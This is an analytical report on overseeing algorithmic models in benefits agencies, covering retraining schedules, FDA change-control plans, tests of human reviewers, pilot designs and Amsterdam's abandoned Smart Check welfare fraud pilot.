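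Outside reports of crime weaken the feedback loop. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, if residents' reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data and crimes found by officers carry the rest, area A eventually receives about 38% of visits, although it has 48% of the crime. Tip-offs from the public might have a similar effect in benefit systems, if they were as accurate as the model assumes.

The model in the proof uses only counts of crimes. A fraud unit also knows how many claims it checked, so it can divide the number of frauds it found by the number of checks and get rates of 10% and 11%. But if it rarely checks the first group, that group's rate will be based on only a few cases. Sending officers to areas at random would avoid the loop, and an agency can get much of the benefit by choosing a fixed share of its checks at random, as DWP does for Universal Credit advances. If 7% of claims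 are unsound, 93 of every 100 random checks fall on people who did nothing wrong, so the checks should be quick and should not delay payment.

Some feedback loops change the outcome that the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a loop self-fulfilling when a model leads to decisions that confirm its predictions. For example, an agency might suspend payments to people who are predicted to fall behind on repaying a benefit debt. Some would then fall behind because of the suspension, and their cases would count as correct predictions when the agency builds the next version. These effects may appear only after a system has been in use for some time, so a three-month pilot could easily miss them.

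### Schedules, alarms and costs

An agency can retrain on a fixed schedule, when errors exceed a limit, or when a statistical test detects drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use until its replacement was ready. The table shows the average accuracy, after the data changed, of models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

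| Data | Fixed schedule | Error limit | Drift detector | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Attacks on computer networks | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule did best on average, though only slightly better than the drift detector on loans. On the simulated data, it was clearly ahead after both sudden and gradual changes. When conditions switched back and forth, the error limit did about four points better than the fixed schedule, but that difference could be due to chance.

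The error-limit alarm reacted to noise and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before anything had changed, while the detector, a widely used test called ADWIN, often missed gradual change. Dasari also tried a set of 590,000 card and online transactions, but excluded it because the changes in the data did not consistently make the model worse. Fraud was so rare in this set that ADWIN used up all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Benefit fraud is also rare, so an agency could have the same problem.

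Dasari found that retraining policy hardly mattered if the model updated itself after every case. But in the experiment, the model received the right answer immediately after each prediction, whereas a benefits agency may wait months for it. If the model changed daily, the agency would also never be using the version it tested.

These models were simple, and none decided benefits. Still, late answers should harm retraining triggered by alarms more than retraining on a schedule, as Dasari also expects. It makes sense for a benefits agency to let an alarm start an investigation or a pause, and to plan retraining for fixed dates and known rule changes. The interval between retrainings must be longer than the time needed to train and test a new version. In Dasari's runs, a schedule with intervals slightly shorter than the delay lost half its retrainings.

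*SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk-control system for online shopping that retrains automatically when a seven-day average of its main quality measure falls by 5%. This trigger is far more precise than DWP's "significant reduction in performance", but the system has a steady supply of cases labelled by experts, which few benefits agencies have.

An agency can also compare the cost of retraining with the cost of the errors it would prevent. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes retraining when the probability that conditions have changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If those costs are $100,000 and $400,000, the agency should retrain once it thinks a change is more than 25% likely. Its starting estimate of that probability should be higher around a policy change.

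*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a method that forecasts how the current model and its possible replacements will perform. The method had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven data sets, which included electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs. On the electricity data, when retraining was expensive, the best schedule in hindsight was never to retrain; the new method retrained 0.1 times on average, and the drift detector ADWIN once. When retraining was cheap, the best schedule retrained 5.6 times, but the new method retrained only 2.5 times.

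They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Over *T* periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

*T* − √(*α* / *L*)

Here *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and *L* is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a quarter and estimates that each error costs $500 and that retraining and testing its model would cost $500,000. Then *α* is 0.1. If each quarter's data can change the error rate by at most one percentage point, the limit for a year is 4 − √10, or about 0.8, so the agency shouldn't retrain that year. Even perfectly timed retraining would prevent at most $300,000 of errors, which is less than the retraining would cost.

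If the agency instead puts the cost of an error at $2,000, the limit rises to 2.4, and one or two retrainings might pay for themselves. An agency that leaves harm to claimants out of the cost of an error will therefore retrain too rarely.

### Testing the new version

Each retrained model needs its own version number and test. M-25-21 uses the term "significant modification" for updates that meaningfully change a system's effect on rights or safety.

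The test should run in shadow mode, on claims that arrived after the training data ended. Qualified staff decide a random sample of those claims without seeing either version's output, and the agency compares each version's output with the staff decisions. Using the same claims for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because neither gets an easier set.

The agency also has to check groups that had no problem before. Suppose retraining lowers the false positive rate for claimants under 25 from 9% to 6%, but raises it for those over 60 from 5% to 8%. An agency that checked only the original fault would call this a success. Amsterdam ran into this problem when it reweighted its welfare fraud model.

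The agency should keep the old version ready, along with its settings and data connections, so that staff can restore it within hours if the new one fails. But if the agency paused the old version for harming claimants, cases should go to the fallback process instead.

### A model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices agree changes to their AI in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan listing the changes along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA explains the process in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), non-binding guidance that it reissued in August 2025.

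A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change and the performance it should achieve. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, what will trigger retraining, how it will test the result, and which scores count as a pass. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

Several of FDA's recommendations would suit a benefits agency. Developers should have no access to the test data. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which prevents a slow decline. If a fraud model were compared only with the previous version, and each update could lower its recall (the share of unsound claims it finds) by two percentage points, five updates could reduce recall from 60% to 50% without any version failing. If a change doesn't meet its criteria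 and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects enough real cases. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs new authorisation to advertise that ability. A benefits plan could allow yearly retraining on the same data fields and small changes to the cut-off, but require new approval before the agency adds a data source or uses a fraud score to refuse claims.

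*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from scans. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old model when that information is missing. Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. The new one found 37 of the 83 people with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and was right about slightly more of the patients without it.

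The new version met the plan's requirement that it be no more than ten percentage points worse. The test shows that the update did no great harm, but the difference of three patients could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the update helped. The margin was also generous for a model that had found only 41% of cases. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts evidently used different lists of devices.

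The comparison with benefits fails in three ways. Medicine often has a better way to check whether a result is correct. Surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the Fibresolve patients, while a benefits agency can only ask another official to apply the same rules. Eligibility, unlike lung disease, also changes when a legislature amends a statute, and no plan can list every future amendment. The most important difference is enforcement. FDA independently reviews the manufacturer's plan, and a manufacturer that departs from it risks seizure of its products or a court injunction. A benefits agency would usually approve its own plan and judge its own compliance, so it should at least publish the plan and give the test data to its auditors.

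### Limiting the number of attempts

Repeated retraining gives a poor model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing its test. If the agency tests three such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 14%. With ten versions it is 40%. Reusing the same sample makes the problem worse, because developers learn which changes raise the score on it.

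An agency could allow two retrained versions per fault and require a written diagnosis before each. A version that the team withdraws halfway through testing should count as an attempt. If both fail, the official who can terminate the system should have to do so or explain publicly why a third attempt would be different.

An agency should also cap how often it repairs a model, even when the repairs succeed. If a model passes its test after each repair but breaches its limit again eight months later, and each repair takes four months, the fallback process will decide claims for a third of every year. The agency would then be paying for both the model and the staff who do its work during repairs.

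## Experiments on human reviewers and on pilot design

Agencies often defend an imperfect model by saying that a person checks its output. DWP cited human review when it kept using its Universal Credit model, and OMB makes human oversight one of its seven minimum practices. This defence holds only if reviewers catch the model's errors. In most pilots, the agency also assumes that the results will show whether the model helped, but that depends on how it chooses the cases it compares.

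### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers show automation bias when they follow a tool's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. They show algorithm aversion when they reject a tool's good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that human oversight offers little protection, because people tend to defer to software and usually choose the wrong cases when they override it. It cites American judges, who regularly depart from algorithmic advice and typically make worse decisions when they do.

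Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study public administration, found less deference in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this effect of ethnicity. It took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

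This comparison can miss a serious problem. If people accepted wrong advice 60% of the time from both sources, the experiment would show no special deference to algorithms, but most of the errors would still go uncorrected.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often a sample of the general public and cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Military training may have made the cadets warier of bad advice, but it didn't seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

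### A fault that showed staff the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides rare evidence from real decisions. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the software labels the call a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, which made some scores wrong.

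De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch. Staff investigated about 45% of calls in both periods, but the share they investigated among calls that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff used their own judgment as well as the scores. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose true score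 was higher, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

The fault tested staff on only one kind of error, though. The model had received wrong facts, and staff could look up the right ones in the county's records. They would find it harder to notice when a model had the right facts but weighed them badly. These staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it can't establish which features of the workplace helped.

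*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool relied too much on history and took no account of context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score.

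### Benefit caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran a randomised experiment with caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people claim benefits such as SNAP. The researchers wrote 770 difficult but realistic multiple-choice questions, with answers verified by experts. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of questions correctly. The others saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

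Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored at least 96%, so the caseworkers must have rejected many correct suggestions. They also accepted wrong ones. On the easy questions, where unaided caseworkers did best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, for example from 75% to 25%.

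Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement of 40%. This must be relative, since even the best suggestions added only 27 percentage points. The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in everyday work, during which caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, some of whom work for the chatbot's developer, Nava, report that such tools can be particularly helpful to newer staff. However, newer staff may also be the least able to spot a wrong answer.

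These caseworkers advise claimants rather than decide claims, but their task is closer to an eligibility decision than hotline screening is. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias studies tasks with a knowable right answer, such as diagnosing a fault, while most research on algorithm aversion studies predictions of what people will do. Whether a household qualifies for food aid usually has a right answer, like the tasks in the automation bias research. Complex tasks and time pressure can also increase reliance on software. The hotline staff could consult the caller's account and a separate database, whereas an official clearing 50 denials a day may see only what the software displays. Benefit reviewers will therefore probably catch fewer errors than Allegheny's staff did.

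### Triggers for failing review

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub note that there is little research on what human oversight should look like in practice. An agency therefore has to test its own reviewers. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers reject.

An override rate means little until the agency knows how often the model is wrong. Suppose an audit sample shows that 10% of recommended denials are wrong. If reviewers override 2%, they are missing at least 80% of the errors, even if every override is correct. If they override 30%, at least 20 of every 100 recommendations were correct and reviewers rejected them anyway. In general, for a model with error rate *e* and an override rate *o*,

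share of errors missed ≥ 1 − *o*/*e*, when *o* is below *e*

correct recommendations rejected, as a share of all recommendations ≥ *o* − *e*, when *o* is above *e*

An override rate of 10% does not prove that human review works, because reviewers could be overriding the wrong cases. They could also easily meet an override target by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

An unopened claimant file is better evidence of rubber-stamping than a fast decision, since some cases are simple. To judge whether reviews are too fast, the agency can time experienced staff as they open and read the necessary documents, then count the reviews that take less time. Records of file access and review time would also help to check the clinicians who review AI-supported denials in Medicare's current pilot.

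The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors among their cases. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. A benefits agency could take recommendations that past audits found to be wrong and return them to the review queue with the names removed. Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not which cases are tests, and no planted decision should reach a real claimant.

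This test needs far fewer cases than an audit of the model, because the agency already knows the right answers and is looking for a large difference. Suppose reviewers should catch 80% of planted errors and the agency wants to detect a drop to 60%. If it plants 29 errors and raises an alarm when reviewers catch 19 or fewer, the risk of a false alarm is about 5% and the chance of detecting the drop is nearly 80%. The illustrative limits below combine the three measures.

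| Signal | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | Less than half the model's audited error rate for a month | Plant 29 errors within two weeks |
| Many overrides | More than twice the audited error rate for a month | Redecide 100 overridden cases to see whether staff or the model was right |
| Fast reviews | More than 20% completed in less time than it takes to read the file | Redecide a sample of the fast ones |
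| Missed test errors | 19 or fewer caught out of 29 | Require a second reviewer for every denial, or pause the model if none is available |

The planted cases should include wrongly applied rules as well as wrong facts, since Allegheny's experience covers only wrong facts. They should also include easy cases, because wrong suggestions did so much harm on easy cases in the chatbot experiment. The agency can also give different reviewers the same wrong denial under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, to test for the bias seen in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment.

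If staff fail the test, the model is in effect deciding many cases alone. An agency that accepted a 10% error rate because it expected staff to catch most errors no longer has grounds to accept it. Retraining the model is the wrong response, because the result gives no new information about the model's accuracy.

DWP avoids some of this problem because its staff never see the score, so they can't defer to it. This works when the score is used to choose cases to check, but an agency can't hide a recommended denial from the person who has to approve it.

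### What each pilot design can detect

Good reviewers are not enough to show that a model is worth having. The agency also needs to know what would have happened without the model, and with each pilot design it can estimate this for some kinds of failure.

| Design | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Model errors, unequal errors between groups, broken data feeds | Staff misusing the output, extra burden on claimants |
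| Random assignment of cases | Worse decisions or longer waits when staff use the model | Habits that staff carry over to cases without the model |
| Random assignment of offices | The same, plus effects on a whole office, such as a backlog | Moderate effects, unless many offices take part |
| Staggered rollout in random order | The same, while some offices are still waiting | Harm that appears after the last office has started |
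| Before-and-after comparison | Large, sudden changes | Anything that a new rule, a recession or staff turnover could also explain |

Shadow mode should usually come first because it can't harm anyone. But it measures the model alone, and results can be different once people are involved. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers were still wrong about a quarter of the time when given suggestions that were nearly always right.

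Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) set out a way to compare decisions made by people alone, by AI alone and by people using AI. The agency randomly chooses which cases come with a recommendation and ensures that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human decision. This design works even when nobody learns which refused claims were sound. Suppose staff decide 1,000 claims with the model and 1,000 without it. Random assignment makes the number of sound claims in each set about the same, though the agency doesn't know that number. If later checks show that staff paid 850 sound claims without the model and 820 with it, the model led them to refuse about 30 more sound claims, though some or all of the difference could be due to chance.

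Random assignment can also reveal benefits that would be missed by measuring only how often workers agree with an algorithm. In a child welfare trial, workers could consult an algorithm for some children but not for others. Children in the first group had 29% fewer hospitalisations for injuries, a fall of six percentage points, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Benefits agencies can similarly track whether people receive what they are owed, instead of whether staff accept the model's advice.

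Staff who use a model in the morning may apply what they learned from it to cases they decide without it in the afternoon, which makes the two sets of cases look more alike. Assigning whole offices to work with or without the model avoids this but requires a much larger audit. If denials were independent, an agency would need to audit about 568 denials with the model and 568 without to show a fall in wrongful denials from 10% to 6%, with a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power. But denials from the same office resemble each other because they share managers and local habits. If the correlation between them is only 0.02 and auditors check 200 denials per office, the total must be multiplied by 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about five. The agency would then have to audit roughly 5,700 denials from about 30 offices.

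Most pilots are much smaller. *10 things to know about pilot studies* warns that pilots typically have too few cases to test a hypothesis. A pilot with 60 audited denials in each group would miss the same fall from 10% to 6% about four times in five. It can still show whether the software works with the office's computers, but the agency shouldn't treat the lack of a clear difference as proof that the model is harmless.

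In a staggered rollout, every office eventually gets the model, in an order set by lottery. Managers are easier to persuade to accept this design, and an early failure harms fewer claimants. Before each new group of offices joins, the agency should schedule a decision on whether to continue, allowing enough time for audit results to arrive. It should also keep some offices waiting until slow harms, such as debts from overpayments, have had time to appear.

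Before-and-after comparisons are easy to run but often misleading. If wrongful denials fall from 12% to 9% in the pilot offices but from 12% to 8% elsewhere, perhaps because of a simpler form, a before-and-after comparison would make the pilot look successful even though the other offices improved more. The Allegheny study also compared periods before and after launch, but the change it found was sharp, came in the month of deployment and didn't coincide with any apparent change in policy or in the calls. An agency that expects gradual improvement can't rely on such a sharp change, so it needs a comparison group and has to keep that group intact until the pilot ends, which Amsterdam failed to do in its welfare fraud pilot.

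### Keeping some cases manual for good

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose making random assignment permanent, where it would normally end with the pilot. An agency would reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the model, and compare the results. They call this prospective benchmarking, and want it to give the agency, courts and the public a concrete test of whether the model's output is valid and legal.

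A hold-out also shows how often ordinary staff would be wrong today, which an audit sample does not. Staff performance before launch becomes a poor baseline as rules and claimants change.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month, denies 20% and reserves 5% for manual decisions. The reserved claims produce about 100 denials a month, so it would take nearly six months to collect the 568 needed to detect a difference between 10% and 6%. The agency should also compare wrongful denials per 1,000 claims, because a model that denies twice as many people would wrongly deny twice as many even if the same share of its denials were wrong.

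The hold-out also keeps some staff in practice at making unaided decisions, a skill that probably helped Allegheny's workers catch wrong scores, and it gives the agency a working fallback process if it needs to pause the model.

The main objection to a hold-out is that it treats similar claimants differently. Two people with the same income and the same children could get different decisions because one was randomly assigned to a caseworker and the other to a model. Entitlement is supposed to depend on the facts of the claim, and neither person agreed to take part in an experiment.

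This objection is weakest at the start, when nobody knows which process is better and claimants already get different answers from different caseworkers. It becomes stronger as evidence accumulates. If three years of results show that 10% of caseworkers' denials are wrong, compared with 6% of the model's, the agency is knowingly sending some people to the worse process. Ending the hold-out would remove that unfairness, but the agency would no longer know whether the model was still better.

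A second look at the reserved cases reduces the conflict. After the caseworker records a decision, the agency runs the model, and a senior official settles any disagreement before the claimant hears the result. The caseworker's first decision still serves as the benchmark, and the claimant gets a more careful decision than most people do. The second look costs more and can take longer, so the agency should limit the extra wait. It also won't catch errors that the caseworker and the model both make. But it answers most of the objection, and reserving a few percent of cases seems worthwhile for any system that denies or reduces benefits.

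### The GAO's practices for pilot design

In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified five leading practices for pilots. A pilot should have measurable objectives, a method for assessing results, an evaluation plan, two-way communication with the people it affects, and an assessment of whether it could work on a larger scale.

GAO's *Data Act* (2016) applied these five practices to OMB's pilot to reduce paperwork for organisations receiving federal money. The design for the contractor part of the pilot lacked a specific methodology, a detailed sampling plan and an explanation of how OMB would draw conclusions from the data. OMB revised the design two months later, and GAO found that the new version at least partly reflected all five practices. An outside review can therefore lead an agency to fix a weak design while there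 is still time to collect the right data.

According to GAO's *Veterans Employment* (2025), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) never wrote an evaluation plan for a five-year pilot that paid for veterans' training in technology. The pilot had more than 20,300 enrolments and cost nearly $262 million, but VA measured only two of the pilot's four objectives. VA proposed a scorecard for training providers in 2020 but had dropped it by December 2023, citing a lack of staff. By then there was also too little time left to collect baseline information. Congress authorised a successor programme in January 2025 without a formal assessment from VA of how best to expand the pilot.

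For a benefits pilot, a measurable objective could be to reduce wrongful denials from 10% to 6% without increasing the longest waits. In its method, the agency would specify the comparator and the number of cases to audit. In its evaluation plan, it would specify who decides whether to expand, when, and on what results. It would also communicate with claimants and the caseworkers who use the tool, since they may notice problems that the measures miss. To judge whether the pilot could scale, the agency would need to include ordinary offices, because two well-staffed offices that volunteered may review the model's output more carefully than others will.

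The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) asks evaluators to assess implementation, evidence of promise, feasibility and scalability. Evidence of promise means that the early outcomes the agency expected have appeared, which is a more realistic aim for a small pilot than proving a lasting effect. An agency that aims only for promise should then expand in stages, keeping a comparison group, instead of going straight to national use.

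Neither list includes a level of harm at which a pilot would end early. A training grant may not need one, since a veteran who gets little from a course can usually try something else. But a benefits agency has to add one to its plan.

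## Pilots that agencies ended: Amsterdam and others

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city tried it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. It had stated its aims, measured its caseworkers' bias and tested the model on applicants without affecting them, which few agencies do. Even so, published accounts disagree about whether the model worked.

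### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the enforcement department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, which can delay payment. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that Smart Check would eventually take over the caseworker's first screening.

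The most detailed evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. The city ran tests on its own data for them. With the algorithm, the city aimed to investigate fewer applicants, have a larger share of investigations prove justified, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform caseworkers.

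Smart Check used machine learning, so it counts as AI by any common definition. It scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Its staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

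To judge fairness, the city counted the people wrongly flagged in each group and divided by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did need investigation. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
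| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. No model can fully avoid this conflict when the groups' true rates differ. The gap also looked smaller on the city's own measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, than on the false positive rate. In this data, about 53% of Dutch applications were sound, compared with 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's standard. But a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant.

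### How the bias changed direction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men, while the city's caseworkers had tended to show the opposite bias.

| Process | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; Dutch nationals |
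| Original model, test without consequences | Men (14% more often than women); non-Dutch citizens (30% more often than Dutch); people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often as Western) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference by nationality; a wider gap between full-time parents and others |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men); Dutch nationals; people with children |

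To correct the bias, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among people whose applications had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people whose applications had been sound, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between features common among migrants and a need for investigation. Wrong flags became nearly equal by nationality, but the team did not try to correct other disparities, and full-time parents fared worse than before. Reweighting also couldn't fix the subjective labels.

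The Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a member of staff. The city promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, but the entry didn't set a number for "better".

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, while the city's research site gives April to August. The number of investigations rose, but the share that proved justified barely changed. Wrong flags now fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, as they had under the caseworkers.

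Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low, and the training data could explain why. A model trained on cases where half the people need investigation will tend to give ordinary applicants high scores. A higher cut-off would have reduced investigations, but it wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias. Running the reweighted model in shadow mode on several months of new applications would probably have revealed both problems before anyone faced a needless home visit.

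### How the city lost its comparator

Before the pilot, the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. During the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city no longer knew which applications caseworkers would have flagged. It could compare its results only with those from earlier periods, when the applicants and their circumstances may have been different.

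The Pulitzer Center's account seems to contradict this, since it says a human reviewed the same applications as the model. The register entry suggests an explanation. Enforcement staff checked the applications that the model had flagged, and staff handling the others could still refer them for investigation. Those checks could show whether a flag was right, but not what a caseworker who had never seen the model's label would have done, which the city needed to know.

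The city could have kept the comparison by having caseworkers screen a random 400 of the 1,600 applications without the model. Four hundred would have been too few to detect a small difference, but enough to show whether the model was sending many more people to investigators.

### Testing the four aims

| Aim | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | Investigations rose | No |
| A larger share of investigations justified | Barely changed, according to Lighthouse Reports; the city's research site reports better performance | Probably not |
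| No bias against vulnerable groups | More wrong flags for women and parents; the city found its bias analysis inconclusive | Not shown |
| Better than caseworkers | No comparison over the same period | Not shown |

The rise in investigations was the clearest failure and the easiest to repair. On its own, it should have led the city to pause the pilot, raise the cut-off and test again. The bias was a better reason to end the project, because the team had tried once to remove it and the new bias was against different people.

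Whether the pilot failed on bias depends on how its aim is interpreted. The city had mainly worried about migrants, and the reweighted model no longer singled them out. But it wrongly flagged women and parents more often, and they can also be vulnerable. If the city had named the groups and the largest gap it would accept beforehand, officials wouldn't have had to decide what counted as failure after seeing the results.

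### Two accounts of the result

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports' summary of its investigation, calls the pilot a failure and the model "both biased and ineffective". The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the results as positive on the chosen measures. By its account, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but couldn't establish whether the model discriminated. The site attributes the end of the project to the city council's concerns.

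The disagreement is partly about the pilot's aims. The research site lists four: better detection, a lower proportion of false positives, less bias, and more transparent decisions. It doesn't list fewer investigations, the aim the model most clearly missed.

The accounts also conflict on false positives. If investigations rose and about the same share were justified, the number of needless ones must have risen too, yet the research site reports that it fell. Confusing the number with the share might explain this. Suppose caseworkers sent 100 people for investigation, 52 of them needlessly, and the model sent 130, 65 of them needlessly. The share of needless investigations would have fallen from 52% to 50%, even though 13 more people were investigated needlessly.

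Lighthouse Reports' account is the stronger of the two on performance. It uses outcome data broken down by group, which the journalists published. The Pulitzer Center's account agrees that the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

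The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six if the model treated men and women alike. The same 22% difference would be stronger evidence if the rates of wrong flags were higher. The city could therefore have observed a bias against women and still been right to call its analysis inconclusive.

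### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council endorsed his decision in April 2024, so the research site is only partly right to emphasize the council. According to the site, he stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project's manager and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model.

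A larger pilot could have set an upper limit on the likely bias, though not with certainty. At a 10% rate of wrong flags, the city would have needed about 1,780 men and 1,780 women to show that the rate was no more than a quarter higher for women than for men. A test of that size would have had a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model and an 80% chance of clearing one that treated men and women equally. It would have required more than twice as many applications as the pilot covered. At the pilot's pace, another year would have supplied at least 3,800 applications, enough to compare men and women but perhaps not smaller groups. The request for more time was therefore reasonable on statistical grounds, provided the extra testing took place in shadow mode.

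Some critics would have opposed Smart Check whatever the results. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment because it considered the checks disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and other variables in response, but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, argued that it was wrong to judge people by data about past behaviour, and recommended stopping the pilot shortly before the alderman ended it. Pilot results can't resolve this kind of objection, so the city should have decided whether it accepted the objection before testing the model on applicants.

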